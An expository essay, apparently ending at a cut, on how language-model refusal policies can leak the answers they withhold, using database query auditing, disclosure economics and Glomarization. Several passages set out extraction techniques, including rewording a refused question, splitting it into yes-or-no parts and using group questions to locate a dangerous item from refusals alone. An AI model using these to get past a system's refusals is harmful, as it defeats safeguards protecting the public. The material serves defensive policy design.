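# Refusal policies that decide on the question and not on the hidden answer

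## How a refusal can reveal the answer it withholds

Companies that run large language models, the programs behind chat assistants such as Claude and ChatGPT, set them up to refuse some questions, mostly because a correct answer could help someone do serious harm. A refusal policy is the rule for deciding which questions to refuse. If the policy is to work out the true answer first and refuse only when it is dangerous, anyone who knows or guesses the policy can infer from a refusal that the answer is dangerous. For example, someone might ask whether method M produces harmful result H. If the system always answers "no" when that is true and refuses otherwise, the person can conclude from a refusal that M produces H.

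The hidden answer is the true answer to a question, which the system or its operator knows and the asker does not. A refusal is answer-dependent if its probability changes with the hidden answer while the question and the earlier exchanges stay the same. Computer scientists encountered answer-dependent refusals in work on databases of personal records, well before chat assistants existed. By 2005 they had a way to refuse without giving the answer away, but a system that uses it also refuses many questions whose answers would have been harmless. The database case is a useful example because a reader can check every step of it with small numbers.

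### Query auditing

A statistical database holds records about individual people and answers questions about groups of them, such as counts, totals, averages and maxima. A hospital might want researchers to learn how many of its patients have some condition without letting anyone learn whether a particular patient has it. Restricting the database to questions about large groups does not achieve this. In *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy*, Dwork and Roth (2014) describe someone who knows that a Mr. X is in a medical database. She asks how many people in it have the sickle cell trait, and then how many people not named X have it. Both questions cover nearly everyone in the database, but the difference between the two counts shows whether Mr. X has the trait.

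Query auditing is one response. A program called the auditor records past questions and replies, and checks whether the reply to each new question, combined with the earlier ones, would expose someone. If so, it denies the question (database researchers write "deny" where writers on AI write "refuse"). Otherwise it gives the true reply. This method has the advantage of giving only exact replies, unlike other protections such as adding random noise to the figures.

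### The maximum of five values

Suppose the database holds one number for each of five people. The numbers can be any real numbers and may repeat. The asker may request the largest value in any group she names, and a breach occurs if she can work out anyone's exact value.

She first requests the maximum of all five, and the reply is 10. That exposes nobody, since any of the five could have the 10. She then requests the maximum of the first four.

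If one of those four people has the value 10, the true reply is 10, and the fifth person's value could be anything up to 10. If none of them does, the true reply is a smaller number, say 7, and the fifth person must have the 10. An auditor that looks up the true reply before deciding will answer in the first case, which is harmless, and deny in the second, which is revealing. But the asker knows how the auditor works, so she can infer from a denial that the true reply is below 10 and that the fifth value is therefore 10. The denial hides the 7 but reveals the fifth person's value, which the auditor was meant to protect.

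With other combinations of questions, a refusal reveals more. Shmatikov's lecture slides, *Query Auditing*, give two examples credited to Kobbi Nissim. In one, the asker requests the sum of three values and gets 15, then requests their maximum and gets a refusal. A maximum above 5 would not expose anybody, because the asker could not tell whose value it was. Only a maximum of 5 would expose anyone, because all three values would then have to be 5, so the refusal reveals the entire database.

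In the other example, a denial combines with a later answer to reveal the values. All values lie between 0 and 100, and a breach now means learning a value to within 1. The asker requests the sum of the first two values, and the auditor denies the request. It would do so only if the sum were extreme, so both values must be near 0 or both near 100. The asker then requests the sum of the second and third values, and the auditor, which treats this question as safe, answers 50. The second value therefore cannot be near 100, so the first two values must be near 0 and the third near 50. The asker has now located all three.

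People draw the same kind of inference about each other. Shmatikov also cites David Duncan, a former Enron auditor at Arthur Andersen, who told a committee that he would like to answer its questions but was declining on his lawyer's advice. Listeners will guess what the answer would have been unless they know that the speaker always refuses such questions, whatever the truth is.

### Why checking a finished list is not enough

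The auditors in these examples have no programming error, but they apply a correct test in the wrong setting. *A Survey of Query Auditing Techniques for Data Privacy* (Nabar, Kenthapadi, Mishra and colleagues, 2008) distinguishes two kinds of auditing. In offline auditing, somebody examines questions that the database has already answered to find out whether the replies exposed anything. In online auditing, the questions arrive one at a time, and the auditor has to prevent a breach by denying the question that would cause it.

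Maximum questions have an offline test, which Shmatikov credits to Kleinberg, Papadimitriou and Raghavan. Each person's ceiling is the smallest reply among the questions that included them, since nobody can exceed the maximum of a group they belong to. The replies expose someone exactly when some question has only one participant whose ceiling equals the reply. Suppose the reply is 10 for all five people and 7 for the first four. The first four then have a ceiling of 7 and the fifth has a ceiling of 10, so only the fifth could have produced the 10, and the replies fail the test. If both replies are 10, everyone has a ceiling of 10, each question has at least four candidates, and the replies pass.

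Used offline, this test leaks nothing, because only the owner of the data sees its verdict. The natural way to build an online auditor is to run the same test before each reply, on the list with that reply added. The asker then sees the verdict, which the auditor computed from the hidden answer, so every decision is in effect a small, unaudited reply about the data.

Denied questions also don't fit the offline test, which needs an answer for each question. An auditor that leaves them out of its record will fail to account for what the asker learned from the denials, as happened with the reply of 50 above. Shmatikov notes that it is not clear how to include denials in the calculation.

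Extra caution doesn't prevent this if the decision to refuse still depends on the data. Another result of Kleinberg and colleagues concerns values that are all 0 or 1, and questions about their sums. No value is exposed if each person has a partner with the opposite value who appears in exactly the same questions, because swapping the two values would leave every answer unchanged. An auditor could require this condition before answering, and so refuse some questions that were safe. But if there are only two people and someone asks for the sum of their values, the auditor answers if the values differ and refuses if they match, so a refusal tells the asker that they match. She doesn't yet know either value, but if one later leaks, she will know both.

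### Simulatable auditing

Kenthapadi, Mishra and Nissim proposed a different requirement for the online auditor in *Simulatable auditing* (2005; journal version *Denials leak information*, 2013). An auditor is simulatable if a second program, the simulator, can reach the same decisions using only the past questions, the past replies and the new question, without seeing the database. The asker has all of those inputs, so she could run the simulator herself and predict a denial before asking. She therefore cannot learn anything about the data from the denial.

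The usual way to meet the requirement is to put the check before the look-up:

1. Take the questions answered so far, their replies, and the new question. Leave the data closed.
2. Consider every dataset that would have produced those same replies.
3. For each such dataset, work out what the new reply would be, and check whether that reply together with the history would expose someone.
4. If this happens for even one of these datasets, deny. Otherwise open the data and give the true reply.

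In the running example, the history is that the maximum of five values is 10, and the new question is the maximum of the first four. One dataset that fits this history is 3, 7, 2, 5, 10. For that dataset the answer would be 7, which would reveal that the fifth person's value is 10. The auditor denies the question because such a dataset is possible, without checking whether the real data resemble it.

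| The five values | True maximum of the first four | Auditor that looks at the true reply | Simulatable auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 7, 2, 5, 10 | 7 | denies | denies |
| 10, 7, 2, 5, 3 | 10 | replies 10 | denies |
| 10, 7, 2, 5, 10 | 10 | replies 10 | denies |

The last column has the same entry in every row, so the asker learns nothing from it. The drawback is that the auditor also withholds the reply of 10 in the second and third rows, where it would have exposed nobody. This is over-refusal, which means refusing a question whose true answer would have been harmless, and it can account for most refusals. If the five values are independent draws from one continuous distribution, the fifth person has the largest value one time in five, so four out of five denials of this question protect nobody directly. They do protect the fifth person indirectly, because if the auditor answered in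 those cases, a denial would reveal that the fifth person has the largest value.

A simulatable auditor can still answer some questions. Suppose the second request is for the maximum of the first three values instead. If the reply is below 10, either the fourth or the fifth person could have the 10. If the reply is 10, any of the first three could have it. The reply would expose no one's value in any dataset consistent with the history, so the auditor then looks at the data and answers. The earlier question was dangerous because it left out exactly one person, which the asker can see as well as the auditor can.

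For maximum questions, the auditor can carry out step 2 with a finite check, even though infinitely many datasets fit any history of this kind. The ceiling test depends only on which replies are larger, smaller or equal. The auditor can therefore try each past reply as a candidate, plus one number in each gap between them and one beyond each end, and discard candidates that contradict the history. The asker learns nothing from a denial she could have predicted, so the auditor can safely leave it out of the record, which also solves the bookkeeping problem.

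### What the 2005 paper proved

Kenthapadi and colleagues proved two positive results, each under a different definition of a breach. They showed that simulatable auditing is possible for maximum questions under what they call the classical definition, in which a breach occurs when the asker can fully determine a sensitive value. The running example uses this definition.

For sum questions, Kenthapadi and colleagues used a weaker kind of breach, called partial compromise. It occurs when the replies cause too large a change in the probability the asker assigns to a person's value lying in a given small interval. Suppose two values are each equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100, and the asker learns that their sum is 150. Neither value can now be below 50, and the probability that the first lies between 90 and 100 has doubled, from 10% to 20%. This may well count as a partial compromise,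 although it is not a breach under the classical definition, because she still cannot determine either value. They showed that a simulatable auditor can meet this stricter standard for sum questions.

The stricter standard seems better for most purposes. Even in the maximum example, after a harmless-looking reply of 10 for the first four people, the chance that the fifth has the largest value drops from one in five to zero, and the classical definition does not account for this change.

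Sums of unbounded real numbers do not need the probabilistic definition. If the asker has the total for people one to three and requests the total for people one and two, subtraction will expose the third person's value whatever the totals are. The auditor can decide from the groups alone, so its decision is already simulatable. When the values have known limits, the groups alone may not be enough to decide. Shmatikov gives three equations: x + y + w = 1, y + z = 1 and x + z = 1. They have many solutions over the real numbers, but if every value must be 0 or 1, the only solution is x = y = 0 and w = z = 1.

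If all values are 0 or 1, any sum might equal the size of the group, which would reveal that everyone in it has a 1. A simulatable auditor using the classical definition would therefore have to deny every sum, starting with the first question. Shmatikov remarks that this pushes a designer towards letting the auditor consult the actual values, which is how denials come to leak information. Under a probabilistic definition, the auditor can instead weigh how likely the revealing datasets are, rather than denying a question because one of them is possible. For a hundred fair coin flips, the chance that all of them are 1 is about one in 10^30, and it would be strange to deny a question about their sum for that reason. However, the auditor then needs an assumption about how the data came about, and its guarantee is only as good as that assumption.

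Both results concern one kind of question at a time. Mixtures are harder because questions that are harmless alone can cause disclosure together, as in the example with a sum of 15. *Statistical Database Auditing Without Query Denial Threat* (2014) proposes a mechanism for mixtures of sums, maxima, minima and deviations. According to the paper, the mechanism's denials do not cause disclosure.

### The same condition for a language model

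The requirement carries over to a language model without much change. Write q for the question, h for the history of the conversation together with whatever else is on the public record, and a for the hidden answer. A refusal is answer-independent if

P(refuse | q, h, a) = P(refuse | q, h) for every possible a.

The condition is that, once the question and the history are fixed, the refusal is statistically independent of the hidden answer. By Bayes' rule, a refusal that meets this condition should leave the asker's beliefs about the answer unchanged. When the condition fails, how far her beliefs move depends on how often the system refuses under each possible answer. A system that refuses at random meets the condition as long as the probability of refusal does not vary with the answer.

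Answer-independence is weaker than safety. A model that never refuses satisfies the equation but gives away every dangerous answer it has. The equation ensures only that denials reveal nothing about the hidden answer, while a simulatable auditor also ensures that the replies it allows do not cause a breach.

The requirement that a refusal not depend on the hidden answer also applies to the whole process that produces the refusal, including the people in it. Suppose an operator tests a hundred methods, finds that three work and puts those three on a blocklist. The software then compares each question with the list and never consults an answer. Someone who gets a refusal about method 17, and answers about its neighbours, has still learned that method 17 works, because the operator used the hidden answers to write the list. The simulatable standard therefore requires the decision to follow from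 the question, past exchanges and a public rule, and a filter that reads only the question can fail it.

Outsiders mostly cannot see how a commercial system reaches its refusals. *Watermark Claims Under Test* (2026), an audit of a production language model, reports an observation about Claude Fable 5.1, an Anthropic model. The model never refused prompts containing forty digits written close together, but it refused 44% of the time when spaces separated the same digits, even though the correct answers were the same. The paper takes this as an indication, though not proof, that the system decides on the prompt and not on the output. That caution is right, and the observation is even weaker evidence of answer-independence. Testing the equation above would require varying the answer while the question stays fixed. This comparison changed only the wording, so the system could still be responding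 to the answer as well.

The condition is harder to apply to language models than to databases, partly because questions to a language model are open-ended. A database accepts maxima and sums over named groups, and a designer can prove what such questions expose in combination. Even for databases, though, Dwork and Roth point out that auditing can be computationally infeasible, and that if the query language is rich enough, there may be no procedure for deciding whether two questions together isolate one person. Ordinary English is richer than any query language, and an asker can split a dangerous question into parts or reword it.

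The second is that nobody has a list of the possible answers. Step 2 of the simulatable check runs over every dataset consistent with the history, and for five real numbers that set is infinite but easy to describe. For "does method M produce result H?" the answers might be yes and no. For "how would one produce result H?" they include every procedure that anyone might write down, most of them wrong, and no program can check them all for danger. So a designer cannot compute whether any possible answer would do harm, the way the database auditor can. Someone has to judge that from the question, for a whole set of similar questions at once, before anyone has looked at the answers.

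## Calculating what a refusal reveals

How much a refusal reveals depends on what the operator is trying to hide. In the database examples, the hidden information was always a value in somebody's record. With a language model, it can be at least four things, and a policy that protects one of them may expose another.

### Four kinds of secret

The simplest is the answer to a yes-or-no question, as in the earlier example of method M and result H.

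A refusal can also reveal whether the model knows the answer. Suppose a model replies "I don't know" when it has no answer and refuses when it has a dangerous one. The asker can then infer from a refusal that the model has an answer, even if she gets no hint of what it is. *Broken Symmetry in LLM Refusal* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the correct answer could still be recovered from a model's internal states while the model was refusing.

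Refusals can also reveal information about private context, which is text that the operator gives the model and the user doesn't see, such as instructions or company documents. If the model is instructed to reply "I don't know" whenever those documents lack the answer, each such reply is evidence about what they contain. *Five Queries Are Enough* (2026) describes a way to infer from such replies whether a particular document is in the collection.

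Private context can also affect replies that aren't refusals. In *Can You Keep a Secret?*, Holtzman and West (2026) gave models a secret word and asked for a short story that didn't mention it or hint at it. A second model then saw two stories written with different secrets and had to pick the one that matched a given word, so guessing would be right half the time. No story contained its secret word, but the second model was right 79% of the time with stories by Llama 4. When told to avoid every theme connected with the word, most models avoided those themes so thoroughly that the second model did worse than chance. With stories by Claude Opus 4.6, it was right 25% of the time. This is also a leak, since reversing the second model's choices would give the right answer 75% of the time.

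Short jokes revealed nothing about the secret, because several models told the same stock joke whatever the secret was. Holtzman and West did not test refusals, but a fixed refusal message should have the same advantage, while a new refusal that the model writes after reading private text may not.

The last kind of secret is knowledge that the developer trained a finished model to forget, a process researchers call unlearning. Chen, Pal and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning Isn't Invisible*, trained small classifiers to tell such models from the originals, using either their text or the internal values computed just before each word. Across four models and two unlearning methods, they report that accuracy can exceed 90% even on prompts unrelated to the removed subject, although the classifiers were more accurate with the internal values than with the text. This classification shows only that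 a model has forgotten something, but its replies about the removed subject were often incoherent, which is a fairly strong hint of what it forgot.

*Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) avoids the incoherence by training the model to reply "No idea". The paper also checks 4,000 replies to neighbouring questions, which the model was supposed to still answer. The exact phrase never appeared, but 3.4% of the replies refused in other words and another 0.8% repeated the refusal wording in garbled form. Users benefit when neighbouring questions still get answers, but the more cleanly the phrase separates forgotten questions from their neighbours, the more precisely an outsider can tell what the developer removed.

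### Requests for instructions

If every correct procedure for producing result H would be dangerous, a system can refuse a request for instructions, such as "how would one produce result H?", without considering which procedure is correct. The refusal depends only on the question, so it reveals little about the answer.

There is also far more to find out, since a procedure with ten steps and four options at each has over a million possible versions. Learning whether the system refused can at best split that list in two. A refusal may still reveal that the model knows a procedure, if it would otherwise have replied "I don't know". The advantage disappears if the asker splits the request into yes-or-no questions about each step and the system decides whether to refuse each one based on its true answer.

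### From 5% to 71%

For a yes-or-no question, Bayes' theorem gives the amount a refusal reveals. Suppose 5% of 2,000 candidate methods are dangerous, and a filter with access to the true answers refuses 95% of questions about the dangerous methods and 2% of questions about the harmless ones.

| | Refusals | Replies | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous candidates | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Harmless candidates | 38 | 1,862 | 1,900 |
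| Total | 133 | 1,867 | 2,000 |

Someone who asks about one candidate and gets a refusal can infer that it is among the 133 refused candidates, 95 of which are dangerous. Her probability that the candidate is dangerous rises from 5% to 95/133, or about 71%. If she gets a reply, the probability falls to 5/1,867, or about 0.3%, even before she reads it.

The same calculation is quicker with odds:

odds after a refusal = odds before × P(refuse | dangerous) / P(refuse | harmless)

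The odds of danger before a refusal are 1 to 19, and the ratio of the two refusal rates is 95/2 = 47.5, so the odds after a refusal are 2.5 to 1. A refusal reveals something about the danger unless the ratio is 1.

The filter catches nearly all the dangerous cases and rarely refuses anything else. This makes it good by the usual standards but, awkwardly for designers, also makes its refusals informative. Halving the false alarms, from 2% to 1%, would raise the probability that a refused case is dangerous to 83%.

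An answer-independent rule has a ratio of 1 by definition. If the system refuses questions about all 2,000 candidates, 100 of the refusals concern dangerous ones, and the asker's probability that a refused candidate is dangerous stays at 5%. However, the system then refuses 1,900 harmless questions instead of 38.

The result also depends on how common dangerous candidates are. If only one in a thousand were dangerous, the same filter's refusal would raise the probability of danger about 45-fold, to about 4.5%. Most refusals would then be false alarms, but they would still narrow the search for someone who can test candidates herself. In the original example, she could test the 133 refused candidates instead of all 2,000 and still find 95 of the 100 dangerous ones.

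### Mutual information

To compare policies, it helps to have one number for the leakage. Information theorists measure uncertainty in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin flip. If an event has probability p, the uncertainty about whether it happens is

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p).

For p = 5% this comes to 0.29 bits, which is low because "harmless" is already a good guess. Mutual information is the average amount by which observing one thing reduces the uncertainty about another. Write A for whether the candidate is dangerous and R for whether the system refuses. Then

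I(A; R) = H(A) − P(refuse) × H(A | refuse) − P(reply) × H(A | reply).

With this filter, the uncertainty is 0.86 bits after a refusal and 0.03 bits after a reply. Refusals make up 6.65% of outcomes, so the average remaining uncertainty is about 0.08 bits. Subtracting this from the initial uncertainty gives the mutual information, 0.20 bits, which is roughly seven-tenths of the initial uncertainty. If the refusal rule does not depend on the answer, the mutual information is zero. These figures cover only whether the system refuses, and the content of a reply may reveal more.

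This average can understate how much a refusal reveals. A person who gets a refusal has learned what the operator most wanted to hide, yet her uncertainty rises from 0.29 bits to 0.86, because 71% is closer to 50% than 5% is. Refusals are also rare, so they have little weight in the average however much each one reveals.

Limiting what anyone can conclude from a single outcome avoids both problems. *Inferential or Differential* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2012) proposes such limits for published databases, with a separate cap on the probability that an outsider could assign to each sensitive value. To keep the probability of danger at or below 10% after any refusal, while still refusing 95% of questions about dangerous candidates, the filter here would have to refuse questions about at least 45% of the harmless candidates, or 855 of them. No cap below 5% can hold for every outcome, because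 the asker starts at 5% and her probabilities after refusals and replies must average out to that.

### Twenty candidates and five questions

Small leaks add up when one person asks many questions. Suppose that exactly one of twenty candidates is dangerous and that the filter never makes a mistake. Asking about the candidates one at a time could take nineteen questions. But suppose the system also accepts questions about groups, such as "does any of these ten produce H?", and refuses whenever the group includes the dangerous candidate. After each question, the asker knows which part of the list contains the dangerous candidate and can discard the rest. At worst the list shrinks from 20 to 10, then 5, 3, 2 and 1, so the asker can identify the dangerous candidate in five questions without receiving a dangerous answer.

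Four two-way outcomes can form only 16 patterns, so they cannot always identify one of 20 candidates. The initial uncertainty is log₂ 20, or about 4.3 bits, and each outcome can remove at most one bit on average. *Multi-Stage Prompt Inference Attacks on Enterprise LLM Systems* (Balashov, Ponomarova and Zhai, 2025) uses the same reasoning, and divides the secret's total uncertainty by the bits each reply leaks to estimate how many questions are needed.

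A filter that makes mistakes slows the asker down, but how much depends on whether the mistakes repeat. In the 5% example, a second refusal about the same candidate would multiply the odds by another 47.5 and raise the probability from 71% to above 99%, provided the filter's errors on the two questions were independent. If the filter would repeat any error it made on the first question, the second refusal adds nothing. A designer usually won't know which case is closer to the truth, and it would be unwise to rely on errors repeating.

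Limiting the leakage from each question separately therefore doesn't protect the secret for long, which is why the database auditors kept a record of past questions. Refusals under an answer-independent rule don't have this problem. If each one reveals nothing given everything that came before, any number of them together also reveal nothing.

### Why buyers read silence as bad news

Economists have studied similar inferences about sellers who choose what to tell a buyer. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) gives the example of a seller with a box of apples. Buyers know that the box holds between 0 and 100 apples and that the seller has counted them. The seller may keep quiet or be vague, but may not lie. If he says "there are at least six apples", buyers conclude that there are exactly six, because with seven he would have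 said "at least seven" and charged more. If he says nothing, they conclude that the box is empty.

Since buyers assume the worst that his words allow, the seller does best to state the true number. Grossman stresses that the buyers need no experience with this seller. They only have to work out who would gain from staying silent.

Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proves a similar result for a salesman who has several pieces of data and can conceal any of them but cannot misreport them. In equilibrium the buyer adopts what Milgrom calls "extreme skepticism", and the salesman discloses everything that matters. Milgrom also considers a buyer who can take in only a few facts. The salesman then reports the most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes the rest are no better than the worst one reported.

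Smith's *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8* illustrates the steps to this conclusion with students whose grade averages are spread evenly from 2.0 to 4.0. If only students above 3.8 report their grades, those who stay silent average 2.9, so everyone between 2.9 and 3.8 would do better to report. Once they do, the silent average drops to 2.45, and more students want to report. This continues until nobody benefits from silence.

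Only part of this applies to a refusal policy. The asker reads a refusal as bad news if she knows that the system refuses dangerous answers. But the later steps of the chain depend on sellers who speak up so that buyers won't confuse them with worse sellers, and a refusal policy has no equivalent. If the policy is to refuse everything above a certain level of danger, a refusal shows that the candidate is above that level, but not that it is the worst possible. The asker can estimate the level from the most dangerous question that the system answers, much as Milgrom's second buyer judges the unreported facts by the reported ones.

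The seller also chooses after looking in the box, but an operator doesn't have to. In a version of the model where disclosure costs the firm something, Smith notes that the firm would prefer to commit in advance never to disclose. Silence wouldn't hurt a seller who could convince buyers that he never labels any box, because they would expect an average number of apples. An operator with a public rule that depends only on the question is in a similar position.

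Finally, Grossman and Milgrom assume that whatever the seller states is true. A language model can misjudge a candidate, and a filter that relies on the model will make the same mistake. The refusal rates in the Bayesian calculation must therefore be the rates for candidates that really are dangerous or harmless, however the model classifies them. The less accurate the model, the closer the two rates are and the less a refusal reveals. If the model could not tell dangerous candidates from harmless ones, the ratio of the two rates would be 1, but the model would be useless as a filter.

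### When the speaker may not know

Milgrom's buyer can in effect verify the statement "I have reported everything I know", and Milgrom doesn't explore the case where the buyer can't. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asks why managers might withhold information even when releasing it would not hurt their firm's future earnings. In the model that Smith's slides attribute to Dye, the manager has, with some probability, no information and no way to prove it. Investors can't tell whether a silent manager has bad news or none, so a manager with bad news can hide among the uninformed.

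Suppose one apple seller in four has not counted his apples, and every quantity from 0 to 100 is equally likely. By Smith's formula, a seller who has counted will stay silent if he has fewer than about 33 apples. Buyers will also expect about 33 apples from a silent seller, because half of the silent sellers have not counted and average 50 apples, while the other half have counted and average about 17. Even if only one seller in a hundred had not counted, buyers would expect about nine apples from a silent seller, where Grossman's buyers would expect none. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* describes a similar case, in which a seller with a bad test result keeps quiet and buyers cannot distinguish him from one whose test was inconclusive.

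A language model often doesn't know the answer, but under Dye's result this makes its refusals safer only if it also refuses when it doesn't know. In the 5% example, suppose the model knows the answer for only half of the candidates, with danger equally common in both halves. If it replies "I don't know" about the others, a refusal still means a 71% chance of danger. These honest replies remove the uninformed cases from the refusals, so a refusal also reveals that the model knows the answer.

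If the model also refuses whenever it doesn't know the answer, the refusals include many ordinary candidates. The probability of danger after a refusal is then about 9%, and the mutual information falls from 0.20 bits to about 0.04. If the model is ignorant about only a tenth of the candidates, the probability is about 30%. Users seem to lose fairly little from this protection, since the model had no answers to give in the added cases, but they can no longer tell whether a question is forbidden or merely beyond the model.

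The protection also depends on the asker being unsure what information the model has. Smith doubts that the uninformed-manager model fits earnings forecasts, since a firm will nearly always know something useful about its own earnings. Similarly, someone who has received correct answers about ninety-nine similar methods has good reason to think the model also has information about the hundredth. This protection will shrink as models gain more information.

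Silence can also become revealing later. *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers* (Jung and Kwon, 1988) considers investors who learn bad news from another source. If the managers then release information showing that things are less bad than feared, investors can tell that the managers had been withholding it. An operator could make the same mistake by refusing questions about method M and then allowing the model to correct an exaggerated rumour about M. The correction would show that the operator or the model had the answer during the earlier refusals, so lifting a refusal can leak information just as refusing can.

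## Choosing which questions to refuse and what to say

A designer who cannot list every possible answer still has to decide which questions to refuse. The simplest rule, an everyday version of the simulatable auditor's test, is to refuse a question if any of its possible answers would be dangerous, whether or not that answer is true. But almost every question has some answer that would be dangerous if true. People who want to keep secrets without lying have run into the same problem, and their discussions are a good place to start.

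### Refusing to confirm or deny

The human version of the rule is called Glomarization, after the Glomar Explorer, a ship that the CIA wanted to keep secret. As Radiolab (2019) recounts, the CIA built the ship to recover the Soviet submarine K-129, which vanished in March 1968 and which the Americans located after Soviet search crews had failed. When journalists later requested records about the project, the agency would neither confirm nor deny that it had any.

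*Glomarization FAQ* (2023), a post by someone who tries to follow the policy in daily life, explains why it has to be consistent. Suppose a man's only crime is urinating in public with a bag over his head, and the police ask him about that and also about murder, bank robbery and drug dealing. If he truthfully denies the other crimes but refuses to answer about the urination, they know he did it. Unless he is willing to lie, he has to refuse all the questions, even those he could truthfully answer with a no.

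Taken literally, this rule would also stop the FAQ's writer from answering "what did you do today?", because one possible answer is "I stole your car". He concedes this and says that in practice he usually answers. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *Meta-Honesty*, thinks this problem rules out consistent Glomarization in ordinary life. Someone who hid a fugitive last night can safely refuse to say what he was doing only if he also refuses after nights when he hid nobody. Because he might have been hiding so many other things, he could never answer anything. Bounded databases have the same problem. In the earlier example of sums of 0s and 1s, a strict auditor would deny every question.

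Yudkowsky also objects on practical grounds that federal agents at the door won't know about the man's long habit of refusing and won't be impressed by it. But he thinks Glomarization works for some questions, such as whether a submarine carries nuclear weapons or whether someone wrote an anonymous book. In these cases, there are few questions to refuse, and listeners understand why anyone would refuse all of them. A chat assistant falls somewhere in between, because its users expect some refusals but ask about everything.

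*Consistent Glomarization should be feasible*, a reply to Yudkowsky, proposes answering with a disjunction, a statement of the form "A or B". For example, when a friend asks whether you got to sleep early, you say "Either I did, or I don't want to tell you what I did." You could say this every day without lying and still have a conversation. The exact wording matters because if the second half were "or I did something I don't want to tell you about", a friend who found out that you had stayed up late would know you had done something you didn't want to tell them about.

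This seems less useful for a language model. For a yes-or-no question, the model would have to say "either M does not produce H, or I don't want to say" whether or not M produces H, so the asker would learn no more than she would from a refusal. She would learn something from an either-or answer to an open question, but a model with something to hide would have to invent a harmless answer for the first half, which would mislead her even though the whole sentence was true.

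A commenter on the post argues that consistency needn't be perfect, because the aim is deniability, so that even a suspicious questioner has no proof to act on. That is reasonable for office gossip, but someone looking for a dangerous method doesn't need proof. In the earlier example, a refusal raised the probability of danger from 5% to 71%, which is more than enough reason to test a candidate.

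*Privacy, Honesty, Imperfect Glomarizing* describes a choice of two out of the three things in its title. Someone who is honest and wants complete privacy has to Glomarize perfectly, which nobody can do in normal conversation. The most promising compromise for a refusal policy is to give up some privacy where little is at stake.

### Weighing a whole class

The *Glomarization FAQ* does this by weighing the possible harms and benefits of answering. When the police question the man with the bag, telling the truth could put him in jail if he did it, and would only make the police like him a little more if he didn't, so he refuses. Suppose he then wins a million-dollar lottery that excludes Canadians, and has to give his address to collect the money. If he lives in Canada, he only loses a little privacy by answering. If he lives anywhere else, he gets a million dollars, so he answers despite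 mildly preferring to keep his address private. In each situation he considers both possible truths and makes the same decision whichever one holds.

The writer notes that the probabilities matter too. With those included, the test for a question class, meaning a set of questions that a policy refuses as a whole, is to refuse if

p × harm > (1 − p) × benefit,

where p is the probability that the answer is the dangerous one, harm is the damage from giving that answer, and benefit is the value of giving a harmless one. The two sides are equal when p = benefit / (benefit + harm). The harm should be averaged over the people who are likely to ask, and should count only what the answer adds to what they could easily find elsewhere.

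The probability p has to be the one an asker would assign from the question and the public record. An operator who already knows the answer would assign 0 or 1, so applying the test would mean refusing exactly when the answer is dangerous, which is the leaky policy the test is supposed to replace. If the operator estimates p badly from public information, the policy will be too strict or too lax, but its refusals still won't reveal anything about the hidden answer.

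In the earlier example, 100 of the 2,000 candidate methods produce the harmful result H. If a harmless answer is worth 1 unit and a dangerous one does 50 units of harm, answering breaks even when the probability of a dangerous answer is 1/51, or about 2%. Suppose it is also publicly known that 400 of the methods belong to a family, F, whose members produce H unusually often.

| Candidates | Dangerous | Harmless | p | Expected harm per answer | Expected benefit per answer | Decision |
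|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 2,000 as one class | 100 | 1,900 | 5% | 2.5 | 0.95 | refuse |
| The 400 in family F | 80 | 320 | 20% | 10 | 0.8 | refuse |
| The other 1,600 | 20 | 1,580 | 1.25% | 0.63 | 0.99 | answer |

If the designer treats all the methods as one class, the system refuses every question, including 1,900 harmless ones. If the designer treats F separately, the system refuses only 320 harmless questions but gives 20 dangerous answers. Those 20 answers do 1,000 units of harm, while its answers to harmless questions provide 1,580 units of benefit.

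Adding those 20 methods to the refused class would reveal them, as the blocklist of tested methods did in the earlier example. The operator can subdivide the remaining 1,600 only by features an outsider could have used. Likewise, if the 20% figure for F came from the operator's private tests, refusing F would reveal to the public that F is worth investigating.

The decision depends heavily on how bad the worst answer is. If a dangerous answer did 1,000 units of harm, the break-even probability would be about 0.1%, and the system would have to refuse all 2,000 questions. For the most severe harms, the test therefore comes close to the original rule of refusing whenever a dangerous answer is possible. It still allows "what did you do today?" because even if one answer in a million did 1,000 units of harm, the expected harm would be 0.001 units against a benefit of almost 1.

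### Where a class leaks

Refusing a class of questions protects the answers only if the system refuses every question in the class. In the standard example, a lawyer asks a witness about an affair. She refuses to say whether she slept with the man in New York or in Chicago, but says "no" when asked about Miami. Her "no" shows that she answers when she has nothing to hide, so the lawyer can take the two refusals as admissions. If she had also refused to answer about Miami, the lawyer would have learned nothing about any of the cities.

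The problem can spread from one subject to another. The *Glomarization FAQ* gives the example of someone who has committed crimes but has never had sex. If he refuses questions about crimes and answers "no" to questions about sex, people can infer that he has committed at least one crime. The FAQ concludes that he has to refuse both kinds of question. The same reasoning could lead him to refuse everything, but the cost-benefit test prevents this if the operator applies the same public threshold to every subject. A refusal about family F then shows only that F is above the threshold, which the asker could have worked out herself.

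A class of refused questions must also include the negation of each question in it. Suppose a system refuses "does M produce H?" but treats "is M free of H?" as a safety question and answers it whenever the answer is yes. The asker can then find out whether M produces H by asking the second question. In *Refusal in Incomplete Databases*, Biskup and Weibert build this requirement into a censor, a program that checks each reply against a list of secrets. If either "true" or "false" would expose a secret, the censor refuses in both cases.

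A "no" can reveal a secret too, and a designer who checks only what "yes" would reveal will miss this. Biskup and Weibert give the example of a medical database in which AIDS and cancer are secrets and influenza isn't. If the asker already knows that a patient has one of the three and that it isn't influenza, then answering "yes" to a question about cancer reveals cancer, and answering "no" reveals AIDS.

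Paraphrases are harder to handle, because nobody can list all the ways to word a question. If the system recognises a forbidden question 95% of the time, and its errors on different wordings are independent, someone who tries ten wordings has about a 40% chance of getting at least one through. The system then fails to block the answer, but its refusals may still reveal nothing about it. They do reveal something if the system recognises the question more reliably when the answer is dangerous, for example because only the dangerous methods appear in its training examples.

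An asker can also break a question into parts. Suppose M produces H exactly when it has two properties, P and Q, and each property has many innocent uses. She asks about P and gets a "yes". The system must now refuse the question about Q, whether or not M has Q, because a second "yes" would reveal that M produces H. If the answer about P had been "no", the system could safely answer about Q, because M could not produce H.

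### What the rule may take into account

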